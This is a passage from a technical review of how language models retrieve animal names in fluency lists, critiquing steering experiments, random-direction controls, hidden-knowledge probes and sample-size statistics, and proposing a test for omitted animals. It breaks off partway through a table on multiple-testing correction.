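Here $h_{L,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $L$ at token position $t$, $d_L$ is a unit vector in the chosen direction, and $r_L$ is the average length of the residual stream at that layer on unsteered text. The coefficient $s$ is therefore the size of the push as a fraction of that average length. Leckie and colleagues set $s$ to 0.5 for most models. A push of that size at right angles to an activation of average length turns the activation by 27 degrees and makes it 12 percent longer.

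This push is large for a single direction. If an activation's length were spread evenly over Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions, its value along any one direction would typically be 1.7 percent of the total length, and the push would be about 30 times that value. Activations probably vary more than an even spread would imply along the directions related to switching, so the real ratio should be smaller. A researcher can measure it by dividing the size of the push by the natural spread of activations along $d_L$.

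The same value of $s$ can also produce pushes of different strengths in different studies. Leckie and colleagues found Qwen2.5-7B easy to disrupt and lowered $s$ to 0.25 in one experiment and 0.1 in the other. But Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used a formula of the same form and could push the same model by 0.3 to 0.8, depending on the behaviour, before its text degenerated. Ong, Sim and colleagues measured the average activation length at the last token of each prompt, while Leckie and colleagues measured it over a reference text. If a few positions in that text had unusually long activations, as the first token does in some models, they would inflate the average, and an $s$ of 0.25 could be a very strong push.

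### Pushing the model into a chosen category

In the first experiment, the model began listing animals without steering. The researchers picked a point where the last two animals shared a category and the last one wasn't in the target category. They then steered the model as it continued from that point and checked whether the next animal was in the target category. They did this 100 times per target category.

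The steering directions are built from J-lens vectors. The vector for a word $w$ is $J_L^\top u_w$ rescaled to length one, where $u_w$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. The member direction for a category is the average of these vectors over all its single-token animals, again rescaled to length one. The label direction is the vector for a single word such as "water". This experiment covers the four models with a J-lens.

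Gemma-2-9B named an animal from the target category with probability 0.68 when steered with the member direction at layer 40, the last layer tested. The highest probability with the label direction was 0.45, at layer 32. Steering with members generally worked better at later layers, while steering with labels worked best at middle or somewhat later layers in most models.

The result at layer 40 is close to what the formula guarantees. With only one or two of the 42 layers left, $J_L$ changes a vector little, so the member direction is roughly the average of the members' rows in the unembedding matrix. A word's output score is the product of its row with the final residual stream. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the push therefore changes the score of word $w$ by

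$$\Delta z_w \approx s\,r_L\;u_w^\top d_L$$

This is positive for practically every member, since $d_L$ is their average. Steering at this point in effect raises every pet's score. If pets start with a total probability of 5 percent and steering adds 4 to each score, their combined odds rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, and their total probability becomes 74 percent. The same addition would raise the pets' probability in any model that turns scores into probabilities, however it searched for its candidates.

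Steering with a category label is a better test because the label usually isn't a valid answer. Steering towards "water" just before the output would make the model more likely to write "water", which isn't an animal. If steering at layer 32 leads the model to write "shark" instead, the ten remaining layers have probably turned a push towards the category into a push towards one of its members.

Other mechanisms could produce the same result. The directions for "water" and "shark" may overlap, in which case steering toward "water" directly makes "shark" more likely. A label may also be an acceptable answer itself. For example, one of Gemma-2-9B's unsteered lists includes "Bird" as an item. A stricter test would steer only with the part of each label's direction that its members' directions don't share, and exclude labels that are animal names or can begin one.

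Leckie and colleagues don't report how often the unsteered model reached the target category from the same points, but the rate was probably low. Gemma-2-9B switches at 29 percent of steps, and if those switches were spread evenly over 20 other categories, it would switch to any given one at about 1.5 percent of steps. The rate would be higher for popular categories, but hardly close to 45 percent. The missing baseline matters more for the weaker effects in other models and layers. The existing runs could provide a useful comparison by showing how often the model names a water animal when steered towards pets.

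Reaching the target category also doesn't always involve a switch. If the last animal is a wolf and the target is pets, "dog" counts as a success, even though the model may have stayed within the canine category.

### Raising and lowering the switch rate

The second experiment used no category words and instead involved adding or subtracting a direction while the model wrote its lists. A probe had learned this direction from the commas before switches and before other steps. If one direction can change how often the model leaves many different categories, it affects something more general than the model's tendency to switch to a particular category.

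For comparison, the researchers also pushed the model in a random direction. They drew a vector $g$ of random numbers, removed any part of it that lay along the switching direction $d_L$, and rescaled it to length one:

$$d_{\text{random}} = \frac{g - (g^\top d_L)\,d_L}{\lVert g - (g^\top d_L)\,d_L \rVert}$$

The random push had the same size as the real one.

The table gives switch rates at one layer per model, chosen here because steering and random pushes differed clearly in both directions. The coefficient was 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.5 for the others.

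| Model and layer | Unsteered | Direction added | Random added | Direction subtracted | Random subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 26 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 14 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 18 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 6 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 16 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

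The result is clearest in Gemma-2-9B, where adding the direction more than doubled the switch rate and subtracting it nearly eliminated switches, while random pushes had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, subtracting the direction raised the switch rate from 0.32 to 0.43. This is a reduction only relative to the random push, which raised the rate to 0.67.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Adding the direction caused more switching than the random push at 19 of 20 layers in Gemma-2-9B, but at only 6 of 13 in Llama-3.2-3B. Even in Gemma-2-9B, subtracting the direction at layers 14 to 22 made the model switch more often than without steering. At layer 20, the switch rate was 0.75 when the direction was added and 0.62 when it was subtracted. At least part of the rise probably comes from disruption, since adding and subtracting should have opposite effects if the direction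 simply encoded a tendency to switch.

Steering is often unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 and reports that steering can work on average while having no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. It was more reliable when the individual pairs of training examples differed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the steering direction. Researchers studying switches could check both conditions. If the difference in activations between staying in a category and leaving it points one way for pets and another way for birds, a single steering direction will work for some categories and not others.

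*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. Steering does almost nothing useful in layers where small changes to an activation have large and unpredictable effects. Layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B might be such a layer. A random push there raised the switch rate to 0.56, while a push along the switching direction raised it only to 0.42.

### What a random direction can rule out

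The random controls in the table vary surprisingly widely. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a random direction gave a switch rate of 0.23 and subtracting one gave 0.64. Random directions have no preferred sign, so the two rates should be nearly equal when averaged over many directions. The gap suggests that the researchers used one random direction, or very few, for all the lists in each condition. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its control, which was a single random draw reused across training runs.

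The very small p-values don't solve this problem. For this comparison, Leckie and colleagues pooled the steps from all the lists and tested whether the switching direction and the random one gave different rates. With thousands of steps, almost any two directions will differ significantly. A more relevant test would try many random directions and count how many change switching as much as the chosen one does. If none of 99 did, the p-value would be 0.01.

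Removing a random direction's overlap with the switching direction makes little difference, because in thousands of dimensions the two are almost at right angles anyway. A bigger problem is that the switching direction is a combination of the 30 directions along which the activations vary most, while a random direction has on average less than 1 percent of its squared length in that 30-dimensional space. Steering along a random direction therefore mostly changes the activations in ways they normally vary little. As a result, the comparison can't distinguish a direction specific to switching from any other direction along which the activations vary a lot. A fairer control would combine the same 30 directions at random, or use a probe trained on shuffled labels.

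Pushes of equal length can also differ in strength. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure the strength of a push by how much it changes the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text. For a small push of length $c$ along a direction $v$, this change is approximately

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^\top F\,v$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. If the output is four times as sensitive along the switching direction as along a random one, pushes of equal length are unequal doses, and the switching push must be halved to match.

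Luo and colleagues matched doses in this way for a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B agree less often with users' false claims. The direction had a larger effect than all 320 random directions and all 320 random combinations of the eight main directions of variation. But the random directions produced 26.5 percent of its effect on average, and directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it produced 73 percent. A steering direction can therefore do much better than chance without being the only one that works, or the right one. Braun similarly found that different styles of training prompt gave clearly different directions that worked about equally well.

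Luo and colleagues also applied their directions to prompts in which the user was wrong and to matching prompts in which the user was right. In three of four comparisons, the steered models contradicted wrong users more but also agreed less with users who were right, as if steering had made them oppose the user regardless of the facts. The switching direction could similarly push a model away from its most likely next word, which would look like exploration because the most likely next animal usually continues the cluster. To test this, a researcher could ask for a list that alternates between pets and sea animals, so that the most likely next animal requires a switch. A direction for switching should preserve the alternation, while a push away from likely words should break it.

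### Repeats and other side effects

Leckie and colleagues show the beginnings of four lists from their layer 26 steering experiment on Gemma-2-9B. The unsteered list and the random control contain no repeats in the part shown. The list produced with the switching direction subtracted starts with horse, dog, cat, cow, pig, goat and chicken, and then returns to cow. Its first 21 entries contain only 10 different animals, with cow and goat appearing four times each. The low switch rate of 0.07 may therefore partly reflect looping. If steering weakens the model's suppression of repeats, the model can stay in a category by repeating its animals, even if it has no greater preference for staying.

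Gemma-2-2B's switch rate of 0.00 at layer 14 raises the same suspicion. Without steering, this model names 41 animals per list, and most categories in the table have fewer than 25. A list that long would almost certainly have to switch categories or repeat animals. Unless the steered lists were much shorter, many probably looped through the same animals.

A high switch rate is ambiguous in a different way, because a model that named animals in random order would also switch most of the time. The printed list for added steering is reassuring on this point, at least for one layer. Its 15 entries include wolf, sloth, octopus, flamingo and platypus, and all are real animals, with only one repeat. Comparing each steered list with shuffled copies of it would show how far its order is from random.

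Other studies have found similar side effects. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that as steering gets stronger, its benefit levels off while repetition and perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) rise sharply. One reason it gives is that steering can suppress the likely continuations, so the model produces repetitive sequences instead. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Steering worked much better for personality traits than for tasks that depend on specific knowledge, such as imitating a public figure.

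Ong and colleagues measured the side effects of steering across 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour changed the other in 33 to 50 percent of the pairs they tested. The similarity of two steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in these effects. So even if the switching direction had little overlap with a direction for repetition, steering along it could still cause repeats.

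They also limited how strongly they steered each behaviour. Perplexity under the unsteered model could rise by at most 20 percent, and at least 30 percent of the content had to be unique. An animal study would need to adapt both limits. Perplexity may miss loops, because loops are easy to predict. It should also rise when steering towards switching succeeds, because animals at switches are less probable to begin with. The printed list with 10 different animals in 21 entries would probably pass the 30 percent minimum, depending on how the researchers counted unique content.

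At each strength, a study should therefore report the number of different animals, the share of entries that are valid animals, the length of the list, and the switch rate with repeats removed. It should also test several strengths, since a single coefficient can't show whether switching changes before the list becomes incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests that a useful range may exist, because in its mathematical model the probabilities of unwanted tokens start to fall while those of target tokens are still rising.

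The most direct test is to steer at a single comma in a list generated without steering, before any loop can develop, and sort the probabilities for the next word. In this invented example, the model has been naming farm animals.

| Next word | No steering | Steering strengthens the category | Steering weakens repeat suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed farm animal | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Farm animal already named | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
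| Any other animal | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Not an animal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of steering lower the probability of a switch from 0.36 to 0.10, so the difference between them shows up in the first two rows instead. Researchers could also prevent the model from sampling any animal it has already named while it writes a whole steered list. If Gemma-2-9B's switch rate still fell to about 0.07, looping would not explain the drop.

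### Whether the model uses the same route by itself

Even steering without side effects could work through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a normally inactive pathway, and the experiment then gives the expected result for the wrong reason.

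Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could notice when an intervention works through a pathway that is inactive on normal text. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, designed to stay inactive on all the normal test sentences, so they knew which interventions depended on them. Measuring how far an altered activation was from its nearest natural neighbours was little help in identifying these interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the activations they produced tended to be closer to natural ones than those produced by other interventions.

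In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, almost no successful interventions relied on unusual activity in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, which Leckie and colleagues also steered, about 30 percent of successful interventions relied on it in one test on matching verbs to subjects. That test deliberately prevented the intervention from using the directions that normally carry the information, so we can infer little from it about how often ordinary steering goes wrong.

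A researcher could apply their detection method to switching by recording the range of each later neuron's activation during natural switches, then repeating the steering while holding every neuron within its range. If the extra switches disappeared, they would depend on activity that natural switches don't involve. If they remained, the result would be less conclusive, because the method often missed pathways in which each value was normal and only the combination was unusual.

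A direction that can cause a switch may not be necessary for one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that an intervention that changes behaviour identifies one sufficient way of changing it, and that other ways may work equally well. Adding the switching direction shows that it can produce switches. Subtracting it comes closer to testing whether it is necessary, but subtracting a vector half as long as the activation goes far beyond removing a natural signal, and can prevent switches by overriding whatever normally causes them.

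A gentler test would take commas where the unsteered model is likely to switch and replace only the value along the switching direction with one from a comma where the model is likely to stay. The change would be small. In Gemma-2-9B, the two kinds of comma differ by only about 0.8 standard deviations along that direction, as implied by the probe's AUC of 0.72 if the values follow bell curves of equal width. A clear drop in the probability of leaving the category would be good evidence that the model's own switches depend on the direction, but a negative result would be ambiguous, as it is in amnesic probing. Leckie and colleagues report no such test.

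## Separating missing knowledge from failed retrieval

If a model writes hundreds of animal lists and never names the okapi, it may have learned almost nothing about okapis, or it may have learned what an okapi is but fail to retrieve the name. The lists look the same in both cases. Psychologists have a standard method for distinguishing these cases in people, and researchers have recently adapted it to language models.

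### Available and accessible memories

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory available if it is still in storage and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They separated the two by testing whether a cue brought back an item the person had failed to recall.

In one experiment, 929 high-school students heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words. A category name came before each word or group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half of the students then wrote down the words they remembered without seeing the category names, and the other half did so with the names on their sheets. The category names helped most with 48 words from 48 categories, raising recall from about 16 words to about 35. Both groups had heard the same words in the same way, so the students without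 the category names must have had many more words in memory than they could recall.

Guessing explains little of this. For one 24-word list, the students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words than the others and got 1.7 more right. Lucky guesses should have added only 0.16 correct words.

The cues helped students reach more categories. In lists with several words per category, students who recalled at least one word from a category recalled an average of 2.32 words from it, with or without cues. A model could likewise omit an animal because it never switches to the animal's group, or because it enters the group and leaves too soon. A category cue should help mainly with the first problem.

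However, Tulving and Pearlstone knew that every student had heard every word. Researchers rarely know what a model retained from its training, so if a cue fails, the model could either lack the animal or have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Failing to recognise an item doesn't prove that it is missing either. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 word pairs until they made no mistakes on two trials, and they still failed to recognise about 10 percent of the words they had learned.

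### Facts that models store but cannot recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) applied a similar distinction to 13 language models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each model answered each question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

- A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of two tests that supplied the original Wikipedia text up to the answer.
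- A fact counted as known if the model passed all four of a set of questions without that text. Two "direct" questions asked for the item that came later in the text (the club), and two "reverse" questions asked for the earlier one (the band).

The researchers ran the four questions with and without thinking, where thinking means that the model writes out intermediate text before it answers. They used the results to sort facts into five profiles: those the model recalls directly, those it recalls only with thinking, those it encodes but can't recall, those it neither encodes nor recalls, and those it hasn't encoded but works out by thinking.

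The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent directly and 11 to 12 percent even with thinking. Missing knowledge was far more common in small models. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 percent of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23 percent at 27 billion. Studies of animal lists have mostly used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so missing knowledge could realistically explain why those models leave out some animals, at least obscure ones.

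Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from Wikipedia's most and least visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones, but it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3 percent of the encoded rare ones. They conclude that rarity affects recall much more than encoding.

But the definitions could produce this pattern by themselves, because encoding requires one success in two and knowledge requires four in four. Suppose a model passes every test of a fact independently with the same probability $p$. Then

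$$P(\text{encoded}) = 1-(1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{known}) = p^4$$

Encoding rates of 99.5 and 94.5 percent correspond to $p = 0.93$ and $p = 0.77$, which would give recall rates of about 75 and 34 percent. That gap is larger than the real one. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the definitions have a smaller effect than this calculation suggests. Still, a fair comparison would use the same number of questions and the same rule for both.

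Comparing direct and reverse questions avoids this problem, since each direction had two questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when asked directly and 74 percent in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. The models could therefore often recognise an answer they failed to produce.

This asymmetry probably matters for fluency lists. Texts typically name the okapi first and then describe it as a mammal of central Africa. To list the okapi when asked for African mammals, a model has to go from the description to the name, so it may be able to answer questions about okapis but still leave them out of its lists.

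### Thinking and reinforcement learning as aids to recall

When models trained to think before answering did so, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so this is good evidence that thinking mostly helps models find what they already store.

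Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested why reasoning helps models recall facts. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, accuracy still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra computation is useful regardless of the text's content.

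The content of the reasoning helps too. The researchers extracted the facts the model recalled while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. In one case, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal until the prompt listed the earlier kings. When a model lists animals, the ones it has already named may help it recall others in the same way.

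Thinking can also mislead a model when it recalls false facts. On one set of questions, the final answer was right 71.1 percent of the time when all the recalled facts were correct, and 32.2 percent when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between answers to the same question. A model may also fail to recall something because it reasons poorly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't, by default, reason in the way that best helps recall, though training can improve this.

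Training can also improve recall without any thinking. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to generate the kinds of answers that were rewarded. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, and the researchers removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27 percent relative to the starting level. Llama-3.1-8B went from 30 to 46 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

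To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from the original model. Of the questions the model first got wrong, training fixed about 52 percent of those where 9 to 16 of the 128 answers were right, and 6 to 13 percent of those where none were. With 256 attempts per question, the original models found nearly as many right answers as the trained ones. Training therefore seems to have made rare correct answers common while adding few or no facts. Training didn't help on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions that the original models answered correctly only 4 to 5 percent of the time.

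Finding no right answers in 128 samples is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. An answer with a probability of 0.5 percent will be missing from 128 samples about 53 percent of the time. Likewise, an animal that appears in 1 percent of a model's lists will be missing from a set of 100 lists about 37 percent of the time. Leckie and colleagues collected 100 lists per model, so their data are too few to show that a model never names a particular animal.

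### Probes for hidden knowledge

All of these tests rely on what the model writes. A probe may detect that a model internally favours the right answer even when the model almost never writes it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models and added the correct answer if it was missing.

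They measured knowledge by how well a score $S$ ranks the set $A$ of right answers above the set $B$ of wrong ones:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a,b) \text{ with } S(a) > S(b)}{|A|\,|B|}, \qquad a \in A,\; b \in B$$

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of generating an answer, or from a linear probe on the activations after the model has read the question and a proposed answer. The next table shows both kinds of score for Gemma-2-9B when asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine.

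| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | near 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | near 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | near 0 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **8/8** |

"Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it first. Across all questions, $K$ was on average 40 percent higher for the probe than for the best output score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

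The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions and removed overlapping facts, so it can't have memorised the answers itself, such as who wrote a particular book. They also trained it on right and wrong answers to the same questions, mostly questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than easy questions from hard ones.

The probe could still have learned to recognize correct answers by their wording. Its correct training examples matched the database's wording exactly, while its wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. The correct answers the researchers added to the test also used the database's wording. A useful control would add answers that are correct for other questions, such as a different book's author, and count how often the probe ranks them first.

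*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how much such controls matter. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" every time it was asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already gave 0.89. Correcting the model's bias towards "yes" with a single threshold adjustment raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. With 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only slightly higher than that of the score difference, at 0.989 compared with 0.980. A probe without access to the premises also reached 0.82, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusions sounded.

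A bias towards "yes" can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change $K$. Plausible wording could explain part of it. *Inside-Out* also asked about obscure facts instead of logic, so the small gain in the logic study doesn't refute its larger one. But *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also found only small gains on two other tasks, where adding activations to output-based predictors raised their AUC by 0.002 to 0.06. Hidden knowledge probably exists, but its size depends heavily on the task and the comparison.

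### A proposed test for omitted animals

The following protocol combines these methods for a fluency list. It is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it.

The researcher first collects at least 300 lists per model, without a short token limit, and picks animals that appear in none of them. If an animal had a 1 percent chance of appearing in each list, it would be missing from all 300 only 5 percent of the time. Each animal then goes through three tests:

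1. **Recognition.** The model answers 20 four-option questions about the animal, such as what it eats or where it lives. Every wrong option is true of another animal in the study, so that no option stands out. Running the questions without the animal's name shows how many the model can guess.
2. **Recall with a category cue.** The model writes 100 lists for the animal's own group, such as rodents. The prompt must not contain the animal's name or any part of it.
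3. **Internal activation.** In the original lists, the researcher uses a lens to check whether the animal ever ranks among the ten strongest unnamed animals in the middle layers.

These invented results show three patterns for a model that never names a dormouse, an okapi or a saola (a rare relative of cattle from Vietnam and Laos).

| | Dormouse | Okapi | Saola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition questions right (guessing gives 5) | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
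| Category lists that include it | 62 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Original lists where it is a strong candidate | 6 of 300 | 210 of 300 | 4 of 300 |
| Most likely reason for the omission | The search rarely reaches rodents | Other animals win | The model lacks the knowledge |

The dormouse is available but not accessible, and the cue brings it back, just as cues brought back words for Tulving and Pearlstone's students. Steering the model towards rodents in an ordinary list should then make the dormouse appear. The okapi does become a candidate, so its retrieval fails at a later stage. The model may be suppressing it along with the giraffe, a close relative it has already named. Blocking attention to "giraffe" would test this.

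For the saola, all three tests suggest that the knowledge is missing, but this conclusion is provisional. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that models become worse at judging whether statements are true when the wording is unfamiliar, so the tests should use several wordings of each question. A model may also choose a wrong option while its activations favour the right one, as *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports. A probe trained on questions about other animals could check for this. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) suggests training a second probe on a different model's activations for the same questions as a control. If both probes do equally well, the first may be detecting something about the questions rather than what this model knows.

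Results are harder to interpret when the model recognises an animal but the other two tests fail, because the link from the group to the name may be missing or just weak. The researcher could then describe the animal without naming it and let the model think before answering. If the name appears, the animal was available. If it doesn't, the model may have only partial knowledge, having learned facts about the animal but not how to get from them to its name.

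High activation without recognition is not enough to show that an animal is available. The template lens uses passages that lead up to a name, so its vector for "saola" could respond to any text about Asian forest antelopes, even in a model that has never learned the word.

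## Checking whether the results are robust and general

In 100 lists generated by Gemma-2-9B, the label of the category the model switched into was more active at the switch than the labels of unrelated categories. Leckie and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-111}$, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were involved. This rules out chance for that model and prompt, but we can't tell from it whether the effect would persist with a slightly different instruction.

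### What counts as one observation

The unit of replication is whatever a study repeats independently to learn how much its result varies. In studies of human memory, it is normally a person. Leckie and colleagues used the list as the unit in most of their tests, although each model wrote all 100 of its lists from the same prompt. This is like testing one person 100 times and erasing that person's memory after each test. The result could be very precise but would still describe only one person. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that treating repeated answers from one model as separate participants inflates the effective sample size.

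With enough lists, almost any difference becomes significant. Suppose the next animal's activation is 0.02 standard deviations lower before a switch, and this gap varies between lists with a standard deviation of 0.2. The test statistic for $n$ lists is then typically

$$t = \frac{0.02}{0.2/\sqrt{n}} = 0.1\sqrt{n}$$

| Lists | $t$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.046 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.0000006 |
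| 10,000 | 10 | about $10^{-23}$ |

The gap is the same in every row, and it barely helps distinguish the two kinds of step. If the activations are normally distributed with equal variance, the gap corresponds to an AUC of 0.506, where 0.5 is chance.

A smaller effect can even have a smaller p-value. Just before an animal's name, the gap in activation was 0.21 standard deviations in Gemma-2-2B ($p \approx 10^{-47}$) and 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B ($p \approx 10^{-35}$). The gap varied less from list to list in Gemma-2-2B, which made the smaller effect easier to detect. In the steering experiment, where the researchers pooled individual steps, a switch rate of 0.32 differed significantly from one of 0.29 (p = 0.0002).

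### Prompts and models as units

To support a claim about language models in general, a study should measure how much the effect varies between prompts and between models. Lin describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Animal lists may be less sensitive to such changes, but testing a single prompt isn't enough to tell.

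Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true effect between prompts and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between lists from the same prompt. With $P$ prompts and $n$ lists per prompt, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Pn}}$$

The next table uses $\tau = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$.

| Prompts | Lists per prompt | Total lists | Standard error |
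|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.030 |

Generating 9,900 more lists from the same prompt barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 100 over 20 prompts cuts it by more than two thirds. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends planning sample sizes around independent units such as distinct prompts.

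Survey statisticians express the same problem as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of lists per prompt and $\rho$, 0.2 in this example, is the correlation between lists that share a prompt. With 100 lists for each of ten prompts, the design effect is 20.8, so the 1,000 lists carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Counting every row of data as independent would have inflated the sample size even more, by over a hundredfold, in one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

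The number of models is an even tighter limit. If there were no real tendency in either direction, all five of Leckie and colleagues' models would still show an effect in the same direction 2 times in 32, or 6 percent of the time. A two-sided test of direction with five models therefore can't reach the usual 5 percent threshold, however many lists each model writes. The models also come from only three families, and related models may share quirks. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) had this problem with 16 models from seven families, so they checked whether their trends also held within families and computed their margins of error by resampling whole families.

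### Choosing a layer

Suppose a probe's true AUC is 0.70 at each of 20 layers, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.74 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the overestimate is usually smaller in practice.

To avoid this problem, a researcher can choose the layer on some of the lists and measure the AUC on the others. Acharya and colleagues did this with 12 layers per model and found that simply reporting the best layer would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), choosing directions on one half of the test data and scoring them on the other did not substantially change the results. So the AUC of 0.72 that Leckie and colleagues report for their best layer is probably not inflated by much.

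Comparisons between models of different depth need more care. Lacosse and colleagues averaged the scores of each model's three best layers and concluded that larger models tend to do better. Their largest model has 80 layers and their smallest 16, so the largest had more chances to get a high score by luck. Acharya and colleagues avoided this by probing the same number of layers in every model.

The choice of layer matters far more for steering. When Leckie and colleagues subtracted the switching direction in Gemma-2-9B, the switch rate ranged from 0.07 to 0.62 depending on the layer, so results from the best layer and a typical one support opposite conclusions. One fair rule would be to steer at the layer where the probe scores highest, since that choice doesn't depend on the steering results. In Gemma-2-9B, this rule selects layer 26, where steering worked well in both directions. Applying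 it to the other four models would show whether that was luck.

Researchers can also choose the steering strength on one set of data and test it on another. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report vectors injected into their activations, chose layers and strengths using two random seeds and tested them on a third. The paper also discloses that it picked the setting for its main analysis after this search, which makes that analysis partly exploratory.

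### Correcting for many tests

Twenty tests at a threshold of 0.05 produce one false positive on average when no effect exists. Leckie and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to tests across layers or list positions. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results a study calls significant. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

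$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the results up to that rank. Here $q$ is the tolerated rate, usually 0.05. This invented example has five tests.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
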